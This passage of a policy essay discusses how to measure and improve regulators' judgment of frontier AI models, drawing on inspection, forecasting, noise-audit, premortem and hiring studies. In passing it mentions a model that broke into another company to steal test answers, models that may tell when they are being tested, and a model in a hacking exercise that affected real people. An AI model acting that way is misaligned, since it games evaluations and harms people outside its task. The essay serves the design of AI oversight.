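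Meanwhile, in September, an association of state bank regulators published questions, documents and risk levels for examiners to use when inspecting AI, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks. The OCC's framework followed in November. OCC officials prepared it with the help of AI and expect to update it regularly. Like the April guidance, it creates no enforceable requirements.

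These documents concern banks that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models, and "model" means different things in banking and AI. The April guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates. An examiner can compare a forecast of loan losses with the actual losses, but a frontier model that writes software and sends emails produces no single number to check.

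## How to test and improve regulators' judgment of AI

Regulators can make numerical forecasts about a frontier model, even though the model itself produces no single number to check. If a former bank examiner estimates a 70 percent chance that a new model will misbehave more than the last one, researchers can later compare that estimate with what happened. They could use such comparisons to measure how well regulators judge AI, rather than infer it from studies of banks and chess.

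### The missing study

The closest model for such a study comes from English hospitals. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 members of hospital inspection teams to rate the same ten short descriptions of services, taken from earlier inspection reports. The descriptions had no correct ratings, so the study could measure how much the inspectors agreed but not how accurate they were.

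A small study of public pharmacies in Uganda, *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, compared inspectors' verdicts with those of a reference inspector. Inspectors from the central agency matched the reference verdict at all eight pharmacies. District inspectors matched it at three, and certified four pharmacies that should have failed. They differed from the reference inspector on only one critical item at each of those four, so an inspector can score nearly every critical item correctly and still reach the wrong decision.

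To test people's judgment of AI, researchers would need past cases with known outcomes. OpenAI's releases could supply some, since the company knows which kinds of misbehavior became more common after each release. Researchers could use evaluation reports with confirmed flaws to test how well people appraise evidence, and incidents that investigators have explained by rerunning the model to test how well they find causes. Such a study could not show whether anyone can foresee an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases of one.

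Suppose researchers recruit 50 former regulators from each of aviation, drugs and banking, along with 50 AI engineers and 50 lay people. Everyone judges the same AI cases. The regulators also judge cases from their old field, which shows how much accuracy they lose when they switch to AI. The lay people should match the regulators in education and reasoning ability. Otherwise, the regulators might do better only because they are more educated or reason better in general.

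The number of cases matters as much as the number of participants. If regulators did better than lay people on 24 of 40 unrelated cases, the result could easily be luck. Even if the two groups were equally good, regulators would do better on 24 or more cases about 13 percent of the time. With 60 of 100 cases, the same proportion, the probability falls to about 3 percent.

Removing names from a case will not always disguise it. Any AI engineer would recognize a model that broke into another company to steal the answers to a test. The researchers could ask participants which cases they recognized and discard their answers about those cases, or use incidents that developers have never publicized. Someone who doesn't know how a case ended should compile its file, using only documents from before the outcome, because a writer who knows the ending may include details that reveal it. Many of the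 cases should be ones where nothing went wrong, because otherwise participants who suspect a problem in every case would score very well.

### Scoring the answers

Participants would give each answer as a probability, and the researchers would measure accuracy with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some researchers use an older version that adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) uses that version and gives a correct 75 percent forecast a score of 0.125.

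Forecasters can expect the lowest, and so best, Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. An examiner who believes the chance of an event is 70 percent, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

Calibration needs a separate check. People are well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. But someone who knew only that 40 of 100 cases ended badly could say "40 percent" for each case and be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell the cases apart. Their Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.24. Someone who said 70 percent for every case that ended badly and 20 percent for the rest would be poorly calibrated, but would score 0.06 and be far more useful to an agency.

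The researchers would also measure how much reviewers agree with each other, because the decision about a developer should not depend on which reviewer it gets. After the first round, everyone would take the same course on frontier models and judge a new set of cases. The second round matters because earlier experience may help people learn faster rather than make them better from the start.

| Result | What it would suggest |
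|---|---|
| Regulators beat matched lay people in the first round | Some of their skill carries over at once |
| The two groups start level, but regulators improve more after the course | Experience helps regulators learn |
| Drug reviewers do well at appraising evidence but not at forecasting | Skill carries over where the tasks share parts |
| Regulators do no better than matched lay people in either round | Their experience adds nothing that the study can detect |
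| Regulators do worse than lay people and are more confident | Their experience misleads them |
| Nobody, including the engineers, beats a constant forecast | The available cues are too weak for anyone |

Written cases would probably underestimate how well regulators judge an organisation, because they leave out the meetings and site visits that judgment depends on. A poor result would be stronger evidence against transfer to AI if the skill tested were appraising evidence, which regulators normally do from documents.

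### Noise audits

An agency can find out whether its staff agree before outcomes are known. In a noise audit, many professionals judge the same cases independently, and the agency measures how much their answers differ. When Daniel Kahneman and colleagues ran one at an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters' prices for the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

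Boyd and colleagues measured agreement among England's hospital inspectors on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individual inspectors reached 0.79 when rating how good a service was, but only 0.34 when deciding which of five headings, such as safety or leadership, the evidence belonged under. Simulated majority votes by groups of five raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.55. Inspectors' professional backgrounds explained little of the disagreement, and changing the mix of professions in a group made hardly any difference.

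Averaging reviewers' judgments helps because independent errors partly cancel out. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reviewers, so the average of four independent reviewers has half the noise of one reviewer's judgment. Averaging does not reduce errors the reviewers share. If the same fluent explanation wrongly reassures four former bank examiners, their average judgment will be as wrong as their individual ones.

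### Broad standards or detailed rules

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) gives reasons to doubt that more detailed rules reduce disagreement among inspectors, though agencies often write them for that purpose. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including one that required a "homelike environment." Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected inspectors to disagree about such vague requirements. They had an experienced nurse rate 50 homes at the same time as the official teams, without discussing the ratings. The nurse's total scores correlated with the teams' at 0.93, and the nurse and the teams gave the same rating for homelike environment at 88 percent of the homes.

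American inspectors had to check hundreds of federal rules, and often more than a thousand counting state rules. Studies that sent two teams to the same homes found that the teams agreed much less.

| American study | Time between visits | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin project, 20 homes | About a month | Both teams cited 8% of all violations |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | One day | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |
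| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | None | Both teams cited 58% of all violations |

Any changes in the homes between visits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The homes had reason to fix their problems after the first visit, yet in Wisconsin and Tennessee the second team found more violations.

After watching 103 nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded that no one could keep a thousand rules in mind. American inspectors used a few familiar rules repeatedly, forgot others, and marked most of the rest as met without discussing them. When they saw a problem, they looked for a rule to cite and had several to choose from, so the detailed rules increased their discretion. Australian teams could discuss the evidence for every standard. Homes could also game detailed instructions more easily. For example, if inspectors counted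 how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents.

Later evidence weakens the contrast. In *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006) had two teams inspect Kansas homes together. The teams' violation totals agreed closely (0.87, where 1 is perfect), but the teams often disagreed about which rule a home had broken and how serious the violation was. Much of the original gap may therefore come from comparing Australian total scores with individual American citations. English hospital inspectors, who used a few broad headings, also agreed much more on how good a service was than on which heading the evidence belonged under. Boyd and colleagues also cite Dutch studies in which inspectors interpreted their criteria very differently from one another, whether the form was loosely or highly structured.

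The Australian study compared inspectors only within the same state, but the researchers suspected serious differences between states. Nurses share an idea of good care, and 93 percent of the homes' nursing directors had taken a course on the standards. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what a safe model looks like, so they would probably agree less at first when applying a few broad standards. An AI agency could still copy the Australian practice of discussing the evidence for every standard, including those a developer seems to meet.

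### Assessing the parts before the whole

Disagreement also arises when people form an overall impression early and fit the details to it. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol* describes a procedure that Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo designed to prevent this. A team decides at the start which aspects of a decision matter, assesses each one separately, and discusses the overall verdict only at the end. Before discussing whether a frontier model should go on sale, reviewers might separately rate how well the tests covered dangerous abilities, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and how quickly the developer would notice a problem after release.

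Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the whole procedure. The best evidence for its main idea comes from job interviews. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer against a fixed scale. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite an earlier analysis in which ratings from structured interviews had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.33 for unstructured ones.

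Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that researchers had inflated many such figures by correcting them wrongly. Their revised estimates are about 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, according to Persona IQ's *Structured interviews* (2026). Under the same assumptions as in the bank supervisor example, an interviewer choosing between two candidates would pick the better one about 64 percent of the time with a structured interview and 56 percent with an unstructured one.

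Hiring differs from judging a frontier model, but bank examiners were also better at judging the parts of a bank's condition than at combining them. An agency could therefore calculate a provisional verdict from the separate ratings and ask reviewers to justify any departure from it in writing. It could then use those records to check whether the departures improved its decisions.

### Training and practice

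The best-tested training teaches probability and takes no more than an hour. From 2011 to 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies and randomly assigned volunteers to receive this training or none. Trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 10 to 12 percent better than those of untrained forecasters in the first two years and 6 to 7 percent better in the last two. A 10 percent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that forecasters also did better when they worked in teams and when the project grouped the top 2 percent together.

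Forecasters who said they had started from how often similar events happened in the past, as one lesson taught, tended to be more accurate. Using the lessons on political science was not linked to greater accuracy, and having taken part in an earlier year made no significant difference. For AI it is harder to say which past events are similar, and the superforecasters, who were good at this method, still underestimated AI progress. The training should therefore help most with questions for which there are similar past cases, such as how often a developer's fixes survive the next release.

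An agency also has to decide whose forecasts to trust. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied predictions of the results of 100 research projects. Expertise in the relevant field did not make people more accurate, and more confident people were less accurate. But people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. These findings favor weighing employees' forecasts by their scored records rather than by their job titles or confidence.

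#### Imagining failure

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. An AI agency could ask its reviewers to suppose that a model they are about to approve has caused serious harm within a year. According to *The premortem*, a 1989 experiment found that people gave about 30 percent more reasons this way, but it did not check whether the reasons were any good. It therefore doesn't support the claim, often made by supporters, that the method makes people 30 percent better at identifying reasons for failure.

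Later experiments give some support for premortems. In a 2016 experiment, 101 program managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to modify a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible, and were better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project. *Improving Planning* tested premortems with 52 army cadets in field exercises, and the teams that used them committed fewer fouls without taking longer to plan.

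Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people who were predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals. Premortems lowered their confidence but did not lead them to do more to improve their results. They also made people more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) reports a failed attempt to replicate an earlier finding that students become less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. An agency that uses premortems should at least ask what its own reviewers missed, because it will be easy for them to answer that the developer lied.

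#### Simulated cases

Practice on simulated cases could give regulators the quick feedback that real AI oversight often lacks, but there is little evidence of how well it works. *Computer Simulation as a Tool for Assessing Decision-Making* describes a pandemic exercise for hospital staff, who afterwards saw more need to improve their organizations' planning. The researchers compared survey answers from before and after the exercise but did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

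A program for nurses offers a better model. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers took the cues expert nurses used to detect infection in newborns, confirmed them at a second hospital, and built a course around them for new nurses. An AI agency could likewise confirm the cues its best evaluators use and teach them to trainees. It could then give trainees real evaluation reports in which someone has planted a flaw, such as a missing set of test runs. Trainees would learn within minutes whether they had found the flaw. They would also learn how the cue relates to the flaw, which seems to help people more than hearing about outcomes alone.

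### Whom to hire

The remedies do not specify who should be trained. An agency could hire career regulators and teach them AI, hire AI engineers and teach them regulation, or pair the two.

Supporters of hiring experienced regulators can argue that they are more independent of the AI industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compare companies that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They want only money from outside the industry to pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. An engineer who owns shares in an AI developer, or hopes to return to one, also has a conflict of interest, which a retired drug reviewer probably doesn't have.

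The three also expect people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource, since private companies increasingly employ them. If technical staff cost $1 million a year each, as one proposal assumes, an agency can't fill every post with them. Regulators are easier to find, and they already know how to demand raw records, document a violation so that it survives an appeal, and refuse an applicant who is in a hurry. State bank regulators, for example, have given their existing examiners written questions about AI.

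The argument for hiring engineers is that the hardest part of the job is finding flaws in technical arguments. AI evaluators found the most important flaw in Anthropic's February report. A regulator without their knowledge may follow every procedure correctly and still approve a useless test. Much of regulatory procedure is also written down, so engineers can learn it from manuals and lawyers. Britain took this approach when it set up its AI Security Institute and recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving. But the institute tests models and does not regulate companies, so its work does not show whether engineers are good at enforcement. During the institute's own hacking exercise, a model affected real people and organizations, which suggests that technical experts could also use colleagues with experience planning dangerous tests.

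Pairing a regulator with an engineer seems the obvious compromise, though the word-puzzle experiment with mixed pairs is only weak evidence for it. A pair also costs more than one person, and the extra money is wasted if the regulator always defers to the engineer. Each partner should record a judgment before hearing the other's, so that the agency can see how often they disagree, who changes their mind, and whether the joint answer is better than either separate one.

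None of the new AI oversight bodies appears to have published figures on its staff's accuracy, so the dispute rests on arguments rather than results. The proposed study could help settle it at little extra cost by assigning participants in the second round to pairs of regulators, pairs of engineers or mixed pairs. If mixed pairs were no more accurate than pairs of engineers, an agency would need another reason to pay for them, such as independence.

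Meanwhile, agencies can choose better among applicants. In a later article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues find that the best predictors of job performance are specific to the job, such as structured interviews, tests of job knowledge and work samples. As a work sample, an agency could ask every applicant to review the same flawed AI evaluation report. But the researchers warn that work samples don't suit jobs that people learn after they are hired. A bank examiner who has never seen an AI evaluation would probably do badly on such a test. An agency that plans to teach its recruits AI should therefore test them first on evidence from a field they know, and on AI after the training.
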